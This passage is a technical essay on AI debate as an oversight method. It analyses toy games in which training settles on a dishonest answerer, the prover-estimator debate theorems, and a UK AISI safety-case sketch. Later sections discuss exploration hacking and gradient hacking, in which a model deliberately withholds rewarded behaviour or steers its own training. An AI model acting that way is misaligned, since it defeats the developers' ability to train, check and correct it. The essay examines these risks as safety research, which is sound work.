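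Part of the difficulty is that the critic's best reply, x = y²/4, depends on the lie. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) proves that honest play is a dominant strategy in a new debate protocol, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. In that protocol, the honest critic uses a fixed sampling rule to choose which claim to examine, so it doesn't need a separate reply for each liar. The toy game has no dominant strategy for the critic. Even in a game that has one, the critic still has to learn it, and training against honest answerers may give it little practice.

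### What the radius measures

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, build the radius into their definition of equilibrium. A pair is an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by moving up to a distance δ. Whether this is a demanding condition depends on δ, on the steepest slope G of the payoff, and on its greatest curvature L:

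- If δ < ε/G, every pair qualifies, because no payoff can change by more than ε over so short a distance.
- If δ < √(2ε/L), at least one such pair always exists, though finding it can be very hard.
- If δ is comparable to the size of the whole set of weights, there may be no such pair, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

In the toy game, G is about 8.75 and L is about 12.1. For a tolerance of 0.1, the condition holds trivially below a radius of about 0.01, and a local equilibrium is guaranteed to exist below about 0.13. The polished lie is 2 away, about 15 times as far, so it lies well outside the range of the guarantee.

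An attempt to measure global exploitability can end up measuring only local exploitability. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, study this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network imitates real data and another tries to detect the imitations. The duality gap is the payoff when the maximiser best-responds minus the payoff when the minimiser does. At (0, 0) in the toy game, the gap is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, the sum of the two players' global exploitabilities.

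Computing the gap exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually estimate it by copying each network and training the copy against its frozen opponent. Sidheekh and colleagues show that the copy may get stuck at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium, so they give it a small random push. At a local Nash point, however, the pushed copy returns to where it started, and the estimate stays close to zero. In the toy game, any push that leaves the answerer below y = 1.26 gives an estimate of 0.

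A neighbourhood can also be the set of strategies a player has the means to find. Oliehoek and colleagues define a resource-bounded equilibrium as a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player's search procedure, run once with its full budget, finds a better reply. The search may include random restarts far from the current weights. If both searches come within ε of a best response, the pair is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Under this definition, a polished lie is in the neighbourhood if the search would find it, however far away it is.

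### When the resting point is the lie

The same cubic can describe a different failure. Drop the term −0.5xy², which leaves

f(x, y) = 1.125y³ − 2.125y² + x²,

and swap the labels. Now y = 0 is a lie, y near 1 is a clumsy version of the honest argument, and y = 2 is the honest argument made well. Dropping the term means that the critic gains nothing by becoming suspicious of a true argument, however fluent it is.

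The pair (0, 0) is still a strict local Nash equilibrium, and the valley of −1.12 remains. The answerer would gain 0.5 by making the honest argument well, but its first, clumsy attempts at that argument lose, so gradient training returns it to the lie.

The critic does not cause the failure here, because x = 0 is its best choice whatever the answerer does, so its global exploitability is zero. The pair (0, 2) is a global Nash equilibrium with value 0.5, and the answerer is honest there. Honesty is the best policy in this game, as the theory of debate predicts, but training would still produce a dishonest answerer.

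### When small steps cannot teach the refutation

In the first game, the critic recovers quickly once it meets the polished lie. If the answerer stays at y = 2, the payoff is (1 − x)² − 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.14 after one step and to −0.09 after two, so the critic soon wins.

The critic then moves on to x = 1, but the answerer does not return to honesty, because (1, 2) is another local Nash point. The answerer loses 0.5 in every debate there. An honest answer would earn 1 against a critic this suspicious, but the answerer would have to cross another valley of about −1.12 to get there.

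A critic can also have a valley of its own. Write g(z) = 1.125z³ − 2.125z² for the cubic, let both weights lie between −1 and 2, and take

f(x, y) = g(y) − ½y² · g(x).

Under the first reading of the labels, y = 0 is honesty and y = 2 is the polished lie. Against an honest answerer the payoff is 0 for every x, so the critic has no incentive to change x. Against the polished lie the payoff is 0.5 − 2g(x). A critic at x = 0 loses by 0.5, and any small change in x increases the loss, which peaks at 2.75 when x = 1.26. The critic does better than at x = 0 only when x is above 1.89, and at x = 2 it wins by 0.5.

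The global equilibrium is (2, 0), where the critic can refute the polished lie, the answerer is honest, and the value is 0. But (0, 2) is also a local Nash point. If the answerer reaches the polished lie while the critic is at 0, the lie will keep winning every time under further training in small steps.

### Three claims to keep apart

The three games correspond to three claims about a trained pair, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

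| Claim | Answers after training | Large change that would pay | What follows from that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest equilibrium, untested critic | True | Answerer switches to a polished lie | The lie wins until the critic trains against it |
| Dishonest equilibrium | False | Answerer switches to a good honest argument | The answerer stays honest |
| Lie beyond the reach of later training | False | Critic switches to a distant refutation | The lie starts to lose |

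The first claim is the mildest, because the answers are true as long as the answerer doesn't change. The danger comes when something other than a small training step changes the answerer, such as new kinds of questions, further training for another purpose, or a different model in its place. A lie that gets past a frozen critic, like the attacks researchers have found against strong Go programs, supports only this claim. It doesn't show that training would have produced the lie, or that the critic couldn't learn to refute it.

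Evidence for the second claim has to include a false answer that the debaters settled on and a true argument that would have beaten it. The answerer needs to try the better argument, and a stronger critic may not help, since the critic in the example is already perfect.

The third claim has the most demanding requirements. The critic must fail to refute the lie even after training against it, and some other critic must be able to refute it. The second condition distinguishes this case from an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. Slow progress in training does not establish failure, since the critic may be on one of the plateaus described in the previous section.

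### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

Weights and behaviour are the same thing in the toy games, but they can differ greatly in a real network, where the judge and the opposing debater see only behaviour.

Networks that behave identically can have very different weights. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the standard explanation that reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A single layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits. A critic gains nothing by practising against a rearranged copy of the answerer it already knows, however different the copy's weights are.

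The opposite case is more worrying for debate. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the changed copies of the larger models clearly beat the original on some task but usually did worse on others. Picking the best of several thousand random copies and combining their answers by vote matched standard reinforcement-learning methods in most tests. A large pretrained model therefore has quite different specialists near it in weight space.

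Whether these copies are near depends on the measure of distance. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005 per weight, but in a model with 7 billion weights it moves the network a total distance of 0.005 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 420. The size of a radius also depends on how the weights are scaled. If the toy answerer stored its weight as y/1000, the polished lie would be 0.002 away and just as hard to reach.

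What the noise changes is less clear. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports the same gains without changing the weights, by adding one fixed random bias to the scores from which the model picks each token. Gan and Isola trace part of the gains to formatting. Some of the specialists may therefore be the same model with slightly different output tendencies.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose an explanation for why such small changes have large effects. They trained one vector per layer, added to the model's internal state in the same way for every input, and compared this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Average accuracy over 17 tasks and 18 models rose from 0.620 to 0.746 with the vectors and to 0.745 with LoRA. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contain only about 40,000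 numbers. They conclude that the model already had the skill and needed only a small change to use it.

Keeping only the part of a LoRA update that was the same for every input preserved 88% of the gain for traits such as a persona or an output format, but only 74% for arbitrary codes that the model could not have known beforehand.

None of these experiments involved debate, but they suggest which lies may be close. A language model is trained on a lot of persuasive falsehood, so a small change may turn an honest answerer into a smooth, confident liar. A lie that needs a fact or technique absent from the training text is more likely to be far away, and so is its refutation.

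A small change in average behaviour can also hide a large change on a single question. If an answerer changes its policy on one question in 10,000 and tells a polished lie there, its average behaviour moves by only 0.01%, but its behaviour on that question is completely different. The relationship between distance in weights and distance in behaviour also shifts during training. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) found that the same change in weights generally altered a network's outputs more in early training than later, so a fixed radius in weight space may allow a larger change in behaviour at the start of a run than at the end.

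### Do large networks have such valleys?

A game with one weight per player may exaggerate the problem. An answerer with a single weight has to cross the valley, while one with a billion weights may be able to go around it. It would be trapped only if moving in each of those billion directions lowered its payoff.

Research on ordinary training supports this objection. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review the evidence that poor local minima become rare in large networks. Separate training runs often find solutions connected by a path along which the loss stays low. They also cite a theorem that, in sufficiently large deep networks with piecewise-linear units, the weights with a loss below any given level form one connected region. From any starting point, there is therefore a path to the best solution along which the loss never rises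 above its starting value.

The objection applies directly to a frozen critic, because finding the best answerer against it is an ordinary one-network problem. In the first game, adding one weight removes the trap. Let this weight, z, be the fraction of debates in which the answerer tells the polished lie, while y governs the rest. Against the critic at x = 0, an answerer with y = 0 earns 0.5z, which rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 as z increases, with no valley to cross.

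Oliehoek and colleagues use the same fact to show that, in a finite game, every local Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies is a global one. A player who has a better reply can always gain by starting to use it with a small probability.

The extra weight also helps the critic. When y = 0 the payoff is x² + z(0.5 − 2x), so z starts to rise, the critic encounters the lie, and x rises in response. If both debaters learn at the same speed in small steps, they spiral in to x = 0.25 and z = 0.25. The critic then has its best worst-case policy, which it could not stay at when y was the answerer's only weight.

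But z works only because some part of the answerer can already produce the polished lie. If z switched the answerer to a clumsy lie instead, the answerer would earn −1 in every debate where it used the switch, so training would turn the switch off. If the answerer can produce the polished lie but gives it a tiny probability, the valley in its reward becomes a nearly flat plateau.

The theorems are also too narrow to support the objection. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) rules out bad valleys for networks with one hidden layer, when that layer has at least as many parameters as there are training examples. But debaters train on a practically unlimited supply of transcripts. Huang and Deng point out that the early physics-based arguments rest on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical networks.

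Bad minima do occur in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) trained such networks to copy a target network of the same width, and many runs ended at one of a few distinct levels of error. With two extra units, almost all the runs reached nearly zero error.

A larger network therefore helps, but regularisation may undo some of the benefit. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) reports that when large weights are penalised, the loss landscape is favourable only if the network is very large and has a suitable starting point. The penalties that keep a debater close to its starting version also change the landscape.

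All these results concern one network trained on one fixed loss. When both debaters are learning, a path open to the answerer at one moment may close at the next because the critic has changed.

The critic could lose to a distant lie even if its loss had no bad local minima. In the first game, its loss against an honest answerer is x², which has a single minimum that training finds easily. The critic is weak against the polished lie because no answerer told that lie during training.

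## What the proofs and the safety case for debate require

In the toy games of the last section, training stopped at pairs of networks that a large change could improve. The theorems about debate assume that no change, however large, would let either side gain more than a small tolerance. The most detailed of these theorems concern prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments.

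### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving described how Beth Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments at OpenAI. She had people debate physics problems before a judge who had not seen them. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then found one she could not fix. A debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

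Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest answerer claims that x is prime, splits the numbers below x into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these statements is false, but to find out which one it would have to factor x, which no published method does efficiently when x is large enough.

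No feasible refutation exists here, unlike in the third game of the last section, so more training would not help and the designers have to change the rules of the debate.

### What the prover and the estimator do

In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The estimator only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate over a yes-or-no question goes d levels deep, the prover breaks each claim into q subclaims, and the designers fix a number ρ in advance.

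1. The prover answers yes or no.
2. The estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability comes out yes or no, and the prover earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It also lists q subclaims that together settle the matter.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, which implies a verdict on the claim above: 1 for true, 0 for false.
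5. If the prover said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the negative of that, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing. In round k, counting down from d, these amounts carry a weight of 1/ρᵏ.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 3 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
7. In round 0 a human judge rules on the remaining piece of evidence, which the prover has to state without seeing the rest of the debate. The ruling replaces the verdict in step 5, with a weight of 1.

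The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the weights are 1/16 for the opening answer and then 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

Now suppose a prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again one level down, the estimator is off by about 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing from the hidden flaw, and the estimator can keep its probability for the false answer low.

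### How much a subclaim may matter

The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts. Let z be the true values of the q subclaims, z′ a random set of values, and M the rule that turns the subclaims into a verdict. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, for every e > 0,

P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ e for every subclaim i  implies  P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρe.

In words, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe, however the errors are correlated. Some common kinds of step have these values when the conclusion is true:

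| How the subclaims support the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|
| All are true, and any one would be enough | 1 |
| All are true, and a majority would be enough | Just under 2 |
| Two-thirds of many are true, and a majority is enough | 4 |
| All q are true, and all are needed | q |

The third row is an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which two-thirds of the published studies show that a drug works. Errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are enough to overturn the majority. An error rate of 1/4 per favourable study can overturn the conclusion every time, if the errors are correlated so that a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong each time.

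An earlier preprint contained an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes that earlier protocol, in which the estimator could give the probability of each subclaim assuming the preceding ones were true. The definition of stability used these conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true without assuming anything about the others.

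In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes objected that the stability condition excluded arguments in which every step has to be right, such as mathematical proofs. The corrected definition admits them, but the protocol loses its advantage when ρ = q. The prime-counting debate of the first section splits a claim into two halves that must both hold, so ρ = 2, and it needs about 100 rounds. An honest prover would be guaranteed to earn only 2⁻¹⁰¹, which is about as hopeless as relying on a critic that picks halves at random.

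The protocol helps when ρ is much smaller than q. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, a critic that picks at random finds a single false endpoint on average once in 1,000 debates. If ρ = 2, training gets a usable signal after on the order of 2³ = 8 debates. Nobody knows how many questions of practical interest have arguments this stable.

### The theorems

The guarantee that honesty is rewarded requires two conditions. The argument must be ρ-stable at every step the debate might visit, and it must be provable, meaning that some permitted prover correctly answers the question and every subclaim that could come up. Suppose each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of the questions. Let V be the prover's average payoff (V = −f in the notation of the earlier sections, since the prover is the leader).

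*Completeness.* There is an honest prover for which, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions,

V ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹  against every estimator, however large.

*Soundness.* For every prover there is an estimator of limited size that achieves

V ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where the designers can make η as small as they like if they allow a larger estimator. Soundness needs neither stability nor provability.

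Completeness follows from the growing weights. Take ρ = 2 and d = 3, and suppose the answer is yes but the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.6. The estimator saves 0.4/16 = 0.025 on the opening reward. If it then rates the subclaims correctly, the verdict is 1, and the prover, having said "too low", collects 0.4/8 = 0.05. To avoid this, the estimator has to misjudge the subclaims as well. Stability means at least one of them must be off by 0.2 or more, and the prover picks that one. The estimator faces the same choice at each level, with errors of at least 0.1 and then 0.05, until the human judge rules and the prover collects 0.05 at full weight. However the estimator spreads its errors, it ends up at least 0.025 worse off than if it were honest.

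To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct an estimator for one particular prover. They start from uniform probabilities and look for a test, built from the prover's own abilities, that distinguishes the estimates from the truth. If they find one, they adjust the estimates in the direction that defeats it. After a limited number of adjustments no such test remains, so the prover cannot tell, on average, which way the estimator is wrong.

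The procedure is a form of gradient descent that nobody can run, because every adjustment needs the true answers, so it shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Ignoring constants, the estimator's size is at most q · 2³ᑫ · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits and each unit may consult the prover once. With q = 3, d = 3 and η = 0.003, this bound is more than a billion times n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the estimator's effort comparable to the prover's, which is true in the sense used in complexity theory, because the factor is polynomial in n, d and 1/η when q is fixed.

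Their equilibrium theorem combines the two results. Recall that in an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium neither side could gain more than α by any change, with the prover committing first and the estimator replying. Take η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and suppose that provability and stability each hold with probability at least 1 − ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. Then if α < ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, in every α-approximate equilibrium that the prover leads,

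P(the prover's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε.

For ρ = 2, d = 3 and ε = 0.05, the divisor is 2⁴ = 16, so the tolerance α must be below 0.05/16, or about 0.0031. The theorem then guarantees accuracy above 75%. The prover's payoff in a single debate can range from about −1.9 to +1.9. If payoffs had a standard deviation of about 1, a developer would need roughly 100,000 debates to estimate an average payoff with a standard error of 0.003. Provability and stability would each have to hold on about 99.7% of questions.

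Longer arguments leave much less room. The estimator's size grows exponentially with q, so each step can have only a few subclaims, and a long argument needs many rounds. With three subclaims per step, three levels give 27 endpoints and ten levels give 59,049. For ε = 0.05 the requirements are:

| ρ | Levels d | Payoff the honest prover can count on | α must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0031 |
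| 2 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.000024 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

### Why a local equilibrium does not satisfy the theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound w, the fraction of questions that a prover in such an equilibrium answers wrongly, by comparing each player's strategy with one alternative.

The alternative for the estimator is the one that they construct for this prover, which would hold the prover to (1 − w)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. The actual estimator comes within α of its best reply, so the prover earns at most

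(1 − w)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η + α.

The alternative for the prover is the honest one. By completeness it would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever the estimator did. The actual prover comes within α of its best commitment, so it earns at least

(1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹ − α.

The upper bound must be at least as large as the lower bound, so w ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)ρᵈ⁺¹ < 5ε. In the example, a prover that is wrong a quarter of the time earns at most 0.0469 + 0.0031 + 0.0031 = 0.0531, which is also the least it must earn, 0.0625 × 0.9 − 0.0031. If it were wrong more often, one side would have an improvement worth more than α.

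Neither alternative has to be near the trained networks. The honest prover gives different answers to a quarter of the questions and supports them with different subclaims. The constructed estimator may judge whole classes of argument in a way the trained one never has. At a local equilibrium neither player gains by a small change, but switching to either alternative may be a large change, so neither inequality follows and w could be anything up to 1.

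By the same algebra, if the prover could gain at most g₁ from any change and the estimator at most g₂, the error rate is at most 3ε + (g₁ + g₂)ρᵈ⁺¹. In the example, an undiscovered improvement worth 0.053 to either side raises this bound to 100%. By comparison, the polished lie in the last section was worth 0.5 in a game with payoffs of a similar size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates of the estimator for every update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against an approximate best response. This raises the timescale ratio τ, which helps with cycling. But a fast follower that learns in small steps leads training to local minimax points, and the theorem concerns global ones. The earlier cosine game showed that a global Stackelberg equilibrium may not be stationary. If the honest equilibrium of a debate were not stationary, a training run that started at it would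 move away.

A prover could still tell distant lies at an approximate global equilibrium. If it lied on one question in 10,000, it would lose about 0.000006 against the constructed estimator, far less than the permitted 0.0031. The theorem limits how many answers are wrong but not which ones. In its 2025 alignment agenda, UK AISI makes the related point that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, while in the worst case for safety an advanced model chooses where they fall.

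### Reading success off the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer "can read off whether training has succeeded" from the prover's expected payoff. If the debaters cannot find stable arguments that they know to be correct, soundness keeps the payoff below a known threshold, so a payoff above it would show that the answers are mostly right. But the soundness theorem bounds the payoff against the constructed estimator, and the developer measures the payoff against the trained one.

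This can fail in the example with ρ = 2 and d = 3. Suppose the prover gives a false answer and knows which subclaim is false. The estimator has learned to accept arguments of this kind, so it gives the answer and every subclaim a probability of 1. The prover earns 1/16 for its answer. In every round it says "too low", which does not change its reward because the verdict and the probability are both 1, and then picks a true subclaim. At the end, the human judge confirms a true piece of evidence. The prover's total is still 1/16, the same as an honest prover earns against an honest estimator.

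Mild doubt about the answer alone does not help this estimator. If it lowers its probability for the answer by 0.1 but still accepts every subclaim, it gains about 0.006 at the start and loses 0.0125 in the next round, so training removes the doubt. It would gain if it also lowered its probability for the false subclaim. But if the network has learned to accept such subclaims, there may be no small change to its weights that does this, and the estimator is then stuck.

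The honest prover's guarantee holds against every estimator, including a stuck one. A payoff well below 0.056 therefore shows either that a better prover exists or that stability or provability fails too often. A payoff above 0.0656 shows that the estimator could do better, because the constructed estimator would limit even a perfect prover to 0.0656. A developer hopes for a payoff between these values, but such a payoff is evidence of honesty only if something else has shown that the estimator is close to a best response.

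Irving has acknowledged a related assumption, that the estimator knows what the prover knows. Asked in the comments on the 2025 post what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator does not, he replied that the two have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Without some rule of this kind, he wrote, a stronger prover should be able to win with arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. The proof meets this condition by letting the constructed estimator consult the prover at every step, but two separately trained networks meet it only if training leads them to.

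### Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation in a different way, and its guarantee for the honest side is stronger in one respect. The 2023 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires the answerer to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could check. The critic names one step as wrong, and the judge examines only that step. In the simplest version, the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T for an argument of T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

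In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest critic always follows the same strategy of checking every step and reporting a false one. This strategy beats every false argument, even one from an opponent with unlimited computing power. It also works on a distant lie, which must still contain a false step. In the newer protocol, by contrast, the estimator's strategy has to suit the particular prover it faces.

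If human judgements vary, the 2023 theorem needs its own stability condition. When the probabilities of the individual judgements change slightly, the probability of the final result must change by at most K times as much. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and the number of judgements grows with K².

This makes the argument longer, because an answerer that proposes a large program has to justify every line, whereas a recursive debate would cover only one function. The debaters must also predict human judgement accurately on every step. The fixed strategy helps only if the critic has learned it. Against answerers that make mistakes only in arithmetic, a critic that checks only arithmetic gets as much reward as one that checks everything, so training gives it no incentive to learn the rest of the strategy.

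### The three premises of the safety case

Buhl and colleagues tried to set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their 2025 sketch concerns an AI research agent that works inside an AI company, in a setting where a few errors do little damage. They divide its first claim, that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, into three premises:

- an efficient pair of models that plays an approximate global equilibrium exists;
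- training has reached a local equilibrium;
- this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

To show that the pair of debaters exists, Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that the estimator needs only polynomially more computation than the prover. The soundness theorem is a proof of this type, but a developer could not rely on it for two networks of equal size, because it allows the estimator a billion or more calls to the prover. Buhl and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether a polynomial-time algorithm could construct the debaters, and nobody can run the construction in the proof.

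Provability is currently another obstacle, because it requires the prover to answer correctly at every level. Irving said in the June 2026 interview that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth, while people can debate for hours. Stronger models may remove this obstacle.

In the safety case for debate, the evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium would be that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. Both observations are weak evidence, because returns also diminish on a plateau that is not an equilibrium, the win rate can stay flat while both networks keep changing in cycles, and a polished lie also looks reasonable.

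A commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's sketch raised the opposite problem. More reinforcement learning would probably keep improving the debaters for as long as anyone measured, so the developer would need to know how good the debaters need to be. The tolerance α in the equilibrium theorem provides a threshold, but it applies to gains from any change of policy, and a training curve records only the gains that training found.

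The argument depends most on the third premise, from local to global. Its first part is that training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence for this, an algorithm that can solve a leader-follower game in time proportional to the size of the game's table of strategies. They add that debate's table is too large for this to help, with something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. They also suspect that debate is one of the slower cases, because a model may know something from long experience that it could argue for explicitly only with an enormous tree of subclaims.

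The second part is that training is more likely to stop at the global equilibrium than at any other point. They think the main threat to this claim is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reward. They call ranking this threat first mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. Another threat is gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training to steer the result. They assume that the system in their sketch is not capable enough to do this. The third is that gradient descent stops at a local minimum instead of the equilibrium. They write that they "do not currently have good evidence against this defeater" (a defeater is a possible fact that would undermine the argument), but hope that learning theory might supply some.

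The admission matters more than its place in the sketch suggests, because the other two premises give no support on this point. In the last section's second game, there was an efficient global equilibrium in which the answerer was honest, and training had reached a strict local equilibrium. Both premises were true, but the answerer was lying. A developer who had proved the existence theorem and confirmed convergence would still have no reason to think that training had avoided this outcome.

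Since poor local minima seem to be rare in large networks, the third premise may still often hold. But the theorem for ρ = 2 and d = 3 requires the remaining gain to be below 0.0031, and no general observation about large networks provides a numerical bound like that.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. A model that understood this could influence its own training by never trying certain behaviour that would earn a high reward. For example, a critic might leave out a counterargument that it knows would win. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a strategic change in exploration that influences the outcome of training, and concludes that it is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable language models.

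When a model deliberately withholds an argument, the training record looks much like an ordinary plateau. Returns diminish, the outputs look reasonable, and the missing argument never appears in the samples. The difference in cause matters for safety. If an argument is missing by chance because it is unusual, more varied sampling might find it. A model that withholds an argument on purpose could keep withholding it under more sampling, and would be most likely to do so on the questions where the argument matters most.

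Exploration hacking also differs from a true local optimum because the model can already produce the argument it withholds, so a tiny change in its weights may be enough to bring it out. At a local optimum, every small change makes the debater worse, and no bad intention is involved. A developer who showed that a model was exploring in good faith would therefore still have to worry about local optima.

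Buhl and colleagues want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing out on high rewards from strategies they have not tried. They see an advantage in not having to define or detect scheming, since it is enough to show that the model is not giving up substantial reward, whatever the reason. Taken literally, such a guarantee would bound how much either debater could gain by changing its policy, and so would cover local optima too. It would also be equivalent to the third premise, and they say they do not know how to obtain it.

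The commenter on the forum version doubts that ruling out exploration hacking in the worst case is easier than alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password that the judge can check but that trial and error would never find. The model could earn a reward by stating the password, but it would do so only if it were willing to share what it knows. On this view, ruling out exploration hacking means ensuring that the model volunteers any knowledge a human could verify, which is most of the alignment problem. The same commenter thinks ordinary exploration might also fail, because the tree of possible debates is exponentially large and training visits very little of it.

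The password is an extreme case, and the commenter accepts that developers could probably handle some forms of exploration hacking in models of limited ability. Buhl and colleagues claim only this much, since they assume a system that is only slightly superhuman. The objection applies most strongly to using the sketch for much more capable models, where the debaters would know many things that no other model could check for by sampling.

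### Other statements of the argument

*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk Pfau gave when the sketch was still a draft, leaves the same gap open. He describes the goal as a protocol that is honest at every equilibrium, plus empirical evidence that training has reached one. He notes that the proofs of efficient convergence apply to convex problems, which don't include today's models. One hope is singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's loss affects what it learns. Researchers might change the weights in carefully chosen directions and check whether a model that seems to have converged stays where it is. Pfau would like training algorithms that provably have no exploration-hacking policies near their equilibria, but he says such results are still far away.

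In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others founded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches alignment theory. Its announcement lists "reachable equilibria" among its research topics, and its founders write that a method like debate is useless if the safe equilibria "cannot be reached by practical training". They aim for guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about the training process, and for experiments that bring real training closer to those assumptions. They do not plan to prove convergence guarantees for neural networks.

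## Evidence from Go, poker and StarCraft

The safety case for debate has no direct evidence that training ends at a global equilibrium, but games offer some indirect evidence. Programs for Go, poker and StarCraft also learn by playing themselves or by solving for an equilibrium, and researchers can test a trained program by training a new opponent solely to beat it. If the opponent wins, the program is exploitable. That doesn't show the program was stuck at a local equilibrium, which the studies below rarely tested.

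### Strength that runs in a circle

Self-play assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats the champion also beats everyone the champion beats. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric game between networks is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each network has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two networks' ratings. In the cyclic part, each network's wins and losses average out to zero.

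Suppose three players specialise in rock, paper and scissors, and having the specialism that beats the opponent's is worth 0.5. The rock player is also 0.3 more skilful than the other two. It beats the scissors player by 0.8 but still loses to the less skilful paper player by 0.2.

The disc game from the same paper is purely cyclic and shows what this does to training. A strategy is a point (v₁, v₂) inside a circle, and its payoff against (w₁, w₂) is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The best small step away from w is in the direction (w₂, −w₁), at right angles to the line from the centre. Each new version therefore beats the one before it, while the sequence circles the centre. After three-quarters of a lap, the current version loses to the starting one by the largest possible margin, though a developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see steady progress.

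Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player can use its early moves to signal at least 1,000 bits while either side can still win. Two strategies can therefore identify each other and then play out a result fixed in advance, with one of them losing on purpose.

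Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that cycles are widest among strategies of middling strength and narrow towards the top, like a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023), a later study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports the same shape in more than 10,000 games played online by people. If the hypothesis held for all strategies, cycles would be a minor problem for very strong programs.

However, a sample of existing players can miss part of a cycle. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the best choice.

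### An attack on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and by then its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from each suggestion. The number of positions the search examines per move, called visits, largely determines how well KataGo plays.

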